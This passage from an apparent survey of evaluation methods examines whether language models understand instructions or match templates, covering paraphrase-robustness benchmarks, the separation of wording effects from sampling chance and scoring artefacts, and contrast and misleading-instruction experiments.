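Sun and colleagues used the students' instructions to test five models from three families. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 tuned on an enlarged FLAN collection, Alpaca is a LLaMA model tuned on instructions that another language model wrote, and T0++ is a relative of T0. They compared how each model did with wordings from its own tuning data and with the students' wordings. The tasks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a more varied collection.

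| Model | Change on MMLU with unseen wordings (points) | Change overall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse overall with unseen wordings, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to phrasing. But the comparison was not a strict test of paraphrases, because the seen and unseen instructions also differed in how specific they were. The seen instructions were general, such as a request to pick one category for a text, while most of the students' instructions for BIG-bench Lite described the particular task.

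On MMLU the students wrote general instructions too, so the comparison is fairer. Four of the five changes were smaller than one point. Sun and colleagues think the MMLU wordings had less effect because they were closer to those in training, and their distance measurements support this. The four lettered options may also make the task so obvious that the instruction hardly matters. If so, the small changes are weak evidence that a model understood the new wording.

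Average accuracy also doesn't show how much results varied among the new wordings. On BIG-bench Lite's question-answering tasks, the standard deviation of Flan-T5 11B's accuracy was 1.8 points across seen instructions and 8.5 across unseen ones. Some new wordings must have worked about as well as the familiar ones, while others did much worse. With only one paraphrase per instruction, the test result could have depended heavily on which paraphrase was chosen.

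A further experiment gives stronger evidence of template matching. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5 11B a familiar instruction from a completely different task with the same form of answer. On average, the model did better with this wrong instruction than with correct instructions it had not seen. They scored whichever permitted answer the model found most probable, so the familiar instruction could not have helped just by making the model's answers valid. More likely, the model worked out the task from the input and used the instruction mainly as a signal to start answering.

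Scaling Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters did not narrow the gap between seen and unseen wordings, though a worked example in the prompt narrowed it slightly. All the models tested are now obsolete, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. The study's design remains useful because the tuning data was public, which made it possible to establish which wordings were new.

### Training models to treat paraphrases alike

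One proposed remedy was to train models to respond in the same way to different wordings. Sun and colleagues added a short prefix to the input and trained it so that an instruction and its paraphrase produced similar output probabilities. On BIG-bench Lite, this raised accuracy with unseen wordings by 1.8 points for Flan-T5 3B and 3.7 points for Alpaca 7B. Exposure to more wordings was not enough, since fine-tuning the whole model on the same paraphrases made Flan-T5 3B more than 9 points worse.

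Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, worked on the model's internal representations. Let *h* represent an instruction together with an input and its output. They paired it with *h*⁺, which has a paraphrased instruction but the same input and output, and with several *h*⁻, which have the same instruction but a different input and output. Training then reduced the loss

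L = −log [ exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁻)/τ) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two representations and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when paraphrases lie close together and cases with different inputs and outputs lie far apart. Yan and colleagues kept the ordinary training objective alongside it, so that the model would still learn to produce correct answers.

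One study used contrastive training to tune Alpaca on 25 datasets from the FLAN collection and compared the result with ordinary further tuning on the same data. The test covered familiar tasks with unseen instructions, including versions with misspellings, substituted words, added nonsense strings or a full paraphrase. Contrastive training raised average accuracy on the unaltered instructions and on all four kinds of change. The largest gain was 4.4 points, for substituted words.

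Contrastive training raised accuracy on paraphrased instructions from 67.9% to 69.4%. It also raised accuracy on the unaltered instructions, from 69.2% to 71.1%, so the gap grew slightly, from 1.3 to 1.7 points. The training made the model somewhat better at these tasks in general and less vulnerable to damaged text, but it did not reduce the average drop in accuracy from paraphrasing.

The training objective has another weakness as a way to teach understanding, because its contrasting cases change the input and output but never the meaning of the instruction. A model could achieve a low contrastive loss by representing the input and output and ignoring the instruction. The ordinary objective discourages this only when the input leaves the task unclear, so a tester should also try a model trained this way on contrast instructions.

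Training on paraphrases also makes it harder to keep test items new. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts and removed only exact matches with their test items. The share of cases in which the model passed all ten versions rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on general instructions slightly lowered that share. The model may have become more reliable, but it had also been trained on the same tasks in nearly the same words. Keeping every variant of a test prompt out of training would distinguish greater reliability from familiarity with the tasks.

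### Separating the three changes in IFEval++

Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt: three rewordings, three versions with an added distractor, and three with a changed requirement or task. The original and its nine variants make up one case in their benchmark, IFEval++. They tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, using strict scoring and requiring success on every version in a set. In the table below, each middle column covers the original prompt and its three variants of one type.

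| Model | Original prompt (%) | With three rewordings (%) | With three distractors (%) | With three changed requirements or tasks (%) | All ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |

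Only the rewordings test whether the model can handle different words for the same request. A distractor adds a formatting demand, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line, that the verifier doesn't check but the model must still satisfy along with everything else. When Dong and colleagues changed a requirement, they prompted the model that wrote the variants to make it harder, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. If the requirement had no number or other setting to change, they changed the task instead.

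GPT-5's score falls from 95.9% to 78.4%, a drop of 17.5 points, or the 18.3% relative decline that Dong and colleagues report. Rewordings alone lower the score by 5.5 points, distractors by 9.4, and changed requirements or tasks by 7.2. These add up to more than 17.5 because GPT-5 failed more than one type of variant in some cases. Removing the rewordings could restore at most 5.5 points, so GPT-5 would still pass no more than 83.9% of cases on the remaining seven versions, and at least 12 points of the fall are unrelated to paraphrasing.

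Even the 5.5-point loss is only partly an effect of wording, since a model has more chances to fail on four prompts than on one. GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one rewording in about 30 of the 541 cases. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 3.2 points with rewordings but about 12 with each of the other two types. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more sensitive to these rewordings, losing 13.2 points from a far lower starting score.

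Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions, which Dong and colleagues offer as evidence that reliability is distinct from accuracy. This higher rank doesn't show that Gemma copes better with paraphrases, because Qwen3-8B, which it overtakes, stays ahead of it when the rewordings are scored separately. Gemma gains its advantage over Qwen3-8B on the distractors and changed requirements.

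Scoring all ten versions together also magnifies the effect of faulty versions. If 1% of the nine new versions were impossible to pass and these were spread at random, about 8.6% of the cases would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues reasonably cite GPT-5's score as evidence that most cases are valid, but some of the 21.6% that GPT-5 did not pass in full may still contain faulty versions.

The prompts that require a response in JSON, a structured data format, would be a good place to look for faulty paraphrases. Six strong models from five developers averaged 92.5% on individual JSON prompts but passed all ten versions in only 52.9% to 64.7% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 each passed all ten in 52.9% of cases. The JSON requirement may become difficult when combined with other formatting demands, or some versions may conflict with the verifier. Reading the prompts that all six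 models failed would help identify the cause.

### A smaller test on paraphrased IFEval prompts

In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases separately from other changes. Their method improves a reasoning model by adding a scaled part of the parameter changes that instruction tuning produced in a related model. To find out whether the improvement was limited to familiar phrasings, they had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of 200 IFEval prompts.

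| Model | Original prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 57.9 | 50.9 | 0.88 |
| Merged model | 61.3 | 61.8 | 1.01 |
| Instruction-tuned model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 65.7 | 64.2 | 0.98 |

IFEval++ requires success on every version, but these scores are averages over single prompts, so having three paraphrases instead of one does not automatically lower them. The reasoning model lost 7 points, while the other two changed by less than 2, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 200 original prompts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the merged model follows the meaning of instructions better, because its advantage over the reasoning model was larger on the paraphrases than on the originals.

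They had used IFEval prompts to decide how strongly to merge each part of the model, so the original prompts were not entirely new to the method. But the merged model did not do worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, as it should have if familiarity with the originals had helped it. The overlap would be a serious problem if the model had done well only on the originals.

Huang and colleagues do not report checking whether GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the original requirements. Faulty paraphrases would probably lower all three models' scores, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between the models, but they could explain some of the reasoning model's 7-point loss. A paraphrase can also make a prompt easier, for example by stating a buried requirement more clearly. A ratio close to 1 may therefore hide losses on some wordings and gains on others. A tester can see these only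 by comparing each paraphrase with its own original.

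## Separating the effect of wording from chance and scoring

A model can pass a prompt and fail a paraphrase of it for reasons other than the wording. It might also have failed the original on a second attempt, or it might have met the requirement in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

A language model usually draws each token at random, using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, so the same request for at most 50 words might produce 48 words on one run and 53 on the next. This variation matters more when the prompt is close to the limit of the model's ability. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the probability that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 2% when *p* is 0.99 and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

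Many testers avoid random draws by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs then give the same or nearly the same text. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change to the prompt can change which one the model takes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. A paraphrase then has much the same effect as a new random draw. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding in *ProSA* and found that models were less sensitive to the prompt when they were more confident of the correct answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models as judges of other models' answers, using only ten questions. Changing to an equivalent prompt made their verdicts less consistent, especially on questions that were already borderline.

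Scoring can also create a difference between wordings. A casual paraphrase might lead the model to introduce a 47-word summary with "Sure, here's a summary in under fifty words:". Strict scoring would count 55 words and fail the response, but this doesn't show that the model misread the limit.

### Repeating the original prompt

To control for chance, the tester runs the original prompt as many times as there are paraphrases, with random sampling on and the same settings for both. If the model passes four of six repeats of the original and four of six paraphrases, its failures on the paraphrases are not evidence that wording affected the results.

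It is better still to repeat every wording, because this shows whether particular wordings fail consistently. Take one prompt with several wordings and *r* runs of each, and let *p*ⱼ be the share of runs that pass with wording *j*. The spread within wordings, *W*, and the spread between them, *B*, are

*W* = average over *j* of [*r*/(*r* − 1)] *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

*B* = variance of the *p*ⱼ − *W*/*r*

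*W* estimates how much results vary from run to run when the wording stays the same. *B* estimates how much they vary because of the wording, after subtracting the differences that chance alone would produce. The table shows two invented prompts, each with five wordings and ten runs per wording.

| Prompt | Passes out of ten, by wording | Mean accuracy | *W* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 8, 7, 9, 7 | 80% | 0.169 | −0.007 |
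| Second | 10, 10, 10, 9, 1 | 80% | 0.040 | 0.151 |

On the first prompt, the wordings differ by less than we would expect from chance, so the tester should treat the slightly negative *B* as zero. On the second, the model nearly always fails with the fifth wording. The tester should first check that this wording is a valid paraphrase, and if it is, the model has a problem with it. A single run of each wording could easily have produced four passes and one failure on both prompts.

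In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied this control to 25 language models acting as judges of text. Each model judged an item under two equivalent instructions, and received each instruction twice. The effect of rewording is the model's agreement with itself across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself when the same prompt is repeated.

When the task was to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating under both wordings 66.8% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 61.6% of the time. When the same prompt was repeated unchanged, Llama gave the same rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 67.0% of the time. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33 percentage points for Llama and about 5 for DeepSeek. Without the repeated prompts, the two models would have seemed about equally sensitive to wording.

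The small figure for DeepSeek is weak evidence that it handles rewording well, because when a judge's verdicts already vary on identical prompts, rewording can lower its agreement only a little further. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion when a judge's agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. They adopted this rule after a wrong setting in a pilot lowered that agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect of rewording.

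Sometimes the effect of wording is clearly larger than chance variation. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compared lists of recommended products, measuring overlap as the number of products on both lists divided by the number on either. Repeating a prompt gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, while swapping synonyms or restructuring the sentence gave 0.288. The language model may not cause all of this difference, because these systems search for documents before they answer, and the search can depend on the exact words of the request.

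How much of the variation comes from wording and how much from chance also depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the responses were but only 4.2% of the variance in how much the models produced. Run-to-run variation accounted for 33.7% of the variance in how much they produced. More runs and more wordings average out both kinds of variation, but not the error from a poor scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this error stays the same however many runs the tester adds.

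### Average, worst case and success on every wording

Once the results are in, there are several ways to summarise them. Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model passes prompt *i* with wording *j* and 0 if it fails, for *n* prompts with *k* wordings each. Then

mean accuracy = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *Y*ᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = minⱼ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *Y*ᵢⱼ

reliable@*k* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *Y*ᵢⱼ

Mean accuracy measures how often the model will succeed if a user chooses one of these wordings at random. Worst-case accuracy is the score with the least favourable wording, which matters to a developer who will use one fixed template everywhere and can't test the alternatives. The third measure, which Dong and colleagues introduced, is the share of prompts that the model passes with all *k* wordings, meaning that a user can choose any of those wordings and still get a correct result.

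The measures can disagree sharply. Imagine ten prompts with ten wordings each, and a model that fails exactly one prompt under each wording. Its mean and worst-case accuracy are both 90%. If it fails the same prompt every time, reliable@10 is also 90%, but if it fails a different prompt with each wording, reliable@10 is zero. (A tester who picks the worst wording separately for each prompt, instead of one worst wording for the whole set, gets reliable@*k* under another name.)

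*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting a model's highest accuracy across wordings for developers who can search for the best one. On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with its best wording and 17% on average, so it could suit an application with a carefully chosen template but not one where users write their own requests. The highest score across many wordings is also biased upwards, because the top wording often scored well partly by chance. Retesting that wording on new test inputs corrects this.

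Zhuo and colleagues instead measure how often two wordings of the same prompt give different results. Their score averages |*Y*ᵢⱼ − *Y*ᵢₗ| over all pairs of wordings *j* and *l*, then over prompts, and they regard a value below 0.1 as high robustness. The score detects changes that cancel out in the average, such as when a wording fixes five answers and breaks five others. But if answers are sampled randomly, a model that passed every prompt 80% of the time regardless of wording would score 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and appear sensitive to wording.

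Researchers can also calculate all of these measures on repeated runs of a single wording. Only the difference between the value for paraphrases and the value for repeats is evidence of an effect of wording.

### How chance lowers reliable@k

GPT-5 passes all ten IFEval++ versions for 78.4% of prompts. If its failures were unrelated, its 95.9% accuracy on the original prompts would give only 66% (0.959¹⁰). The actual share is higher because its failures cluster on certain prompts. If prompt *i* has success rate *p*ᵢ, the expected share of prompts passed on all *k* tries is the average of *p*ᵢᵏ, which is at least as large as the *k*th power of the average *p*ᵢ.

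Suppose a model always passes 73% of the prompts and has an 85% chance on each attempt at the other 27%, whatever the wording. Its mean accuracy is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85, or 95.95%. The share of prompts for which it passes all ten versions is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85¹⁰, or 78.3%. The second figure is lower because the model has ten chances to fail each of the harder prompts, not because wording affects it. Both figures almost exactly match GPT-5's.

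Failures cluster more on some requirements than on others. On prompts that forbid certain words, GPT-5 passed 97.3% of individual versions and passed all ten versions in 75.0% of cases. On word counts, it passed fewer individual versions (96.0%) but passed all ten in 88.0% of cases. These percentages imply 13 failures across 12 cases for forbidden words, and 20 failures across only 6 cases for word counts. The word-count failures probably reflect a few hard or faulty cases. A failure in only one of a case's ten versions could come from chance, awkward wording or a fault in that version, and only repeated runs could distinguish these causes.

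As a control, Dong and colleagues sampled four models ten times on each original IFEval prompt. The last column of the table below shows the results expected if the ten attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Same prompt, all ten runs (%) | Ten versions, all passed (%) | If failures were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 20.2 |
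| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 43.9 |

For the three Qwen models, more than half of the fall from one attempt to ten versions also appears when the prompt never changes. For Llama 3.3 70B, about a third does. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeats used random draws and the ten versions used greedy decoding. The rest of the fall doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, since six of the ten versions add a distractor or change the requirement or task.

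A fairer test would compare a model's score on the original instruction and its three rewordings with its score on four runs of the original. Nobody has published the score for four runs, but for Qwen3-8B it should lie between 87.6%, its score on one attempt, and 71.0%, its score on ten. Qwen3-8B's score on the four wordings, 79.5%, falls inside that range, and Llama's 88.9% falls inside the equivalent range for Llama. These results are therefore compatible with rewording having either no effect or a modest effect on each model.

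Another experiment in the same paper suggests that many failures were near misses. When Qwen3-8B had three attempts at each version and needed to pass only once, the share of cases in which it passed all ten versions rose from 58.8% to above Llama's 71.0%. A model that had misunderstood a request would be unlikely to satisfy it so often on a second or third try.

A large fall in reliable@*k* is therefore not by itself evidence of template matching. A high value doesn't rule it out either, since a model that always writes two sentences will pass every paraphrase of "at most 50 words". Better evidence would be a wording that the model repeatedly fails to follow, on many different tasks, while it follows other wordings of the same requirement.

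### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt template and measured "performance spread", the gap between the highest and lowest average scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite score changes in this literature of up to 76 points from formatting alone.

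Mizrahi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on paraphrases, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. They had a language model paraphrase the instructions for 25 of the tasks, removed the faulty versions by hand and kept more than 175 wordings per task on average. The choice of wording affected accuracy to a statistically significant degree on 21 of those 25 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%.

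But some of their most striking examples look like scoring failures. Asked which of two words was longer, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% with one template and 70% when the same template put the words in quotation marks. An older OpenAI model, asked which of two words rhymed with a third, went from 3% to 78% when "the word" became "a word". A model that didn't know the answer and guessed between the two words would score about 50%, not 3% or 4%. The models must have chosen the wrong word almost every time or, more plausibly, replied in a form that the benchmark's script didn't recognise.

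Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of error explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on questions from six benchmarks, with each question in 12 templates, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional way was to score multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options without letting it write a reply, and to score most open-ended questions with a program that extracted the answer and compared it with the reference. In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply and a second language model judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

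On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. The problem was therefore rigid scoring, which a well-written program can avoid as well as a judge can.

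A judge that is too lenient might hide real differences, so Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in each of the 12 templates. The human marks agreed closely with the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong across the templates.

That leaves 27% of questions on which the template changed the result at least once. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. A nearly constant average can hide many such changes, which is why Zhuo and colleagues measure sensitivity prompt by prompt. They used a language model to extract answers on MATH, to reduce scoring errors, and still found some sensitivity in all eight of their models. But both groups used greedy decoding without repeats. Borderline choices should be most common on hard questions, so these changes may reflect uncertainty about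 the answer more than difficulty with the wording.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, avoided answer matching altogether. For *N* equivalent prompts *x*ᵢ and the responses *y*ⱼ that a model gives to them, their index is

ψ = [1/(*N*(*N* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |log[P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|

where *L*ⱼ is the length of response *j* in tokens. The index is high if a response that was probable after one prompt becomes much less probable after another. Among eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning did not reliably lower it, while a single worked example in the prompt almost always did. Rigid scoring can't explain these results. But the index also rises when a model expresses the same correct answer in different words, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, so a high value need not mean that the model handles any wording badly.

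### Evidence from 2026

Bellibatlu and colleagues respond to the artefact argument by testing the judges it relies on. Among judges with stable verdicts, rewording the judge's instruction lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement was true, and 3.4 to 4.5 for choosing between two texts. These drops are a good reason to keep the judge's instruction fixed and report it. They do little to weaken the main finding of Hua and colleagues, because that study's judge was also given the correct answer and its verdicts were checked against people's. Hua and colleagues' results do show that the choice of judge can matter. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini's standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged itself.

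Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brittlebench* that models are sensitive to prompts. They altered questions from popular benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to such alterations. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the worst alteration of each type.

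| Model | Typos and spacing (points) | Added symbols or blank lines (points) | Paraphrases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lowered scores far less than typos did for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. Choosing the worst of three kinds of paraphrase exaggerates the loss a little, but that is hard to accept as the full explanation for GPT-5, because the same choice gave none of the other seven models a loss above 1.2 points. These paraphrases reworded the questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reworded instructions. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by standardising the language.

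They ran each prompt once, so their figure for the variance due to prompts includes any run-to-run variation, and they describe it as an upper limit. Prompts can also account for a large share of the variance while lowering accuracy only slightly. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, little variance remains, and a few borderline questions can account for most of it.

On this evidence, rigid scoring probably caused many of the largest swings in the older studies, and paraphrasing has a small effect on the average accuracy of most recent models. Its effect on single prompts is less clear, because most of the studies that found changes did not run each prompt more than once.

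Tests built on IFEval need no judge, but their verifiers can still be too rigid. A tester can score every response under both the strict and the loose rules that come with the benchmark. If the difference in scores between two wordings nearly disappears under loose scoring, the rewording has mostly changed how the model introduces or formats its answer. If the difference remains and the same wording keeps failing over repeated runs, the wording has a real effect.

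## Removing or reversing the meaning of an instruction

A model that ignores the instruction, like the one that always writes two sentences, can pass a test on every paraphrase of it. Suppose a prompt contains a film review and the question "Is this review positive? Answer yes or no." A model trained on thousands of reviews labelled by tone may work out the task from the review alone.

To expose this model, the tester has to keep the review and change the question. "Is this review longer than 100 words? Answer yes or no" is a contrast instruction for the same input. If the review is positive and short, the correct answers are yes and no, so a model that always judges tone must get one of them wrong. But if the review is negative and short, both answers are no, and the pair reveals nothing. For instructions *i* and *i*′, the tester should therefore keep only inputs *x* for which no output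 is correct under both:

C(*i*, *x*) ∩ C(*i*′, *x*) = ∅

The model should get credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. A model that gives the same answer to both questions about a review then scores zero, and one that guesses yes or no at random scores 25%.

Some experiments leave out the instruction or replace it with an unrelated sentence that doesn't ask for a different task. If the model still does the original task, it didn't need the instruction, but it might still follow a different one if given it. Similarly, most people who see "7 + 5 =" on a blank page would write 12, but they would write 35 if asked for the product.

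### Irrelevant and misleading prompts in 2021

The best-known early experiment of this kind is in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* by Webson and Pavlick (2021). They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis |
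|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | none |

Webson and Pavlick gave the models up to 256 labelled examples in each template and measured accuracy on new cases. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. From these examples, they all learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt, did significantly worse only with null templates.

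These results show that something other than the template's meaning made learning faster. They are weaker evidence that the models couldn't understand the templates, because the labels always followed the inference task, even when the template described a different task. A model that correctly answered "is this a sports news?" would have been marked wrong on many examples until it learned to ignore the question.

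The results without labelled examples are harder to dismiss. T0++, the most broadly trained version of T0, scored 78% with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?". Every hypothesis was grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question as asked would have said yes each time and scored 52.7%. Still, T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. After 16 examples, it no longer did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, as one would expect if the examples had made the task obvious.

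The models were much more sensitive to the choice of answer words. When ALBERT had to output "no" for an implication and "yes" otherwise, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the normal labels. A small T0 model learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from an instructive one with "cat" and "dog". So the models responded to the meaning of some words in the prompt, though often not to the description of the task.

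The inference task and the misleading task often had the same answer, which weakened the experiment. In a sample of 30 examples that one researcher labelled by hand, 17 were implications but only one was a paraphrase. A model that answered the paraphrase question perfectly would have said no to the other 29 and still matched the inference label on 14 of the 30.

### What people do with the same prompts

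Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly without a useful instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They gave 22 of the templates, lightly edited, to paid participants, to T0++ again and to three other models. For the misleading templates, they chose only examples on which the inference task and the stated task had opposite answers. Each participant answered one test question, with no feedback, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier questions. The researchers collected 597 responses and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly.

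The table shows how often the answers matched the inference task for two of the templates.

| Template | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 11B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark about Middle English | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| "Does that have the same meaning as" | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

When the prompt was an irrelevant remark, people still did the inference task about as often as the models did. They seem to have found it the obvious thing to do when given two related texts and a yes-or-no choice. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not evidence that it processes instructions differently from a person.

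People followed the instruction in the misleading template, while the models mostly did not. This supports the original criticism, at least for these models. GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models across all ten misleading templates, but its results varied widely, and it failed on the template in the table. The model scores for a single misleading template are also imprecise because each is based on only five examples.

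In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues showed students 32 examples in a row and told some of them after each answer whether it matched the inference label. One student, who had been instructed to identify paraphrases, soon realized that the feedback was for a different task and switched to inference. Of two students given a grammar instruction, one eventually switched too and the other remained confused. With so few students, this is only suggestive, but it supports the objection to the 2021 training results. Some people also abandon an instruction when feedback contradicts it, so a model that does this may still have understood the instruction.

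Human baselines can also mislead because they depend on the test conditions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated a reading test on which people had clearly beaten language models. When participants could no longer look back at the text while answering, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat. This condition may not be fairer, because a model can draw on the whole prompt while it answers. But the size of the human advantage depended on whether people could reread the text, a detail that readers of the original score could easily have missed. Before claiming that people would behave differently from a model, testers should give people the same items and report the test conditions.

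### Training with the meaning removed

If models need the meaning of instructions to learn from them, they should learn poorly when that meaning is removed. Kung and Peng tested this with the SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS tasks, whose instructions contain a task definition and worked examples. They cut the definition down to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted it for the other tasks.

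A T5 model with 770 million parameters did almost as well when trained and tested on these stripped definitions as on the full ones. This held with 10 to 800 training examples per task. For the larger LLaMA 7B, stripping the definitions lowered classification accuracy from 59.2% to 56.6% and the overlap with reference texts on other tasks from 48.8 to 45.8.

Kung and Peng also kept the definitions and replaced the worked examples with ones whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, the models were almost as good as those trained with correct worked examples. With 200, correct worked examples gave a slight advantage. But wrong worked examples in the test prompts lowered scores, even for models trained on wrong ones.

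Kung and Peng concluded that the models might be learning only superficial patterns, such as the form of the answer. But when they stripped the definitions, each prompt still contained worked examples from which the model could infer the task, and when they corrupted the examples, each prompt still contained the definition. The experiments therefore show that definitions and examples are largely redundant with each other, but they don't show that models can't use either. A stricter test would remove both from the same prompts.

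Another of their results suggests that some models do use definitions. Alpaca 7B, which they tested without any training on these tasks, scored 44.4 on the tasks with free-text answers with the full definitions and 34.8 without them. On classification tasks, where the list of labels remained, removing the rest of the definitions lowered its score by only 3.4 points.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the whole instruction. They took 1,030 pairs of requests and responses and trained two pretrained models on the responses alone. This response-only training could teach a model what a good answer looks like, but not which answer belongs to which request. In a blog post with the same title, Hewitt recalls expecting the result to be a nonsense model.

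The models followed instructions fairly well. A language model judged their answers against those of models trained on the complete pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
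| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

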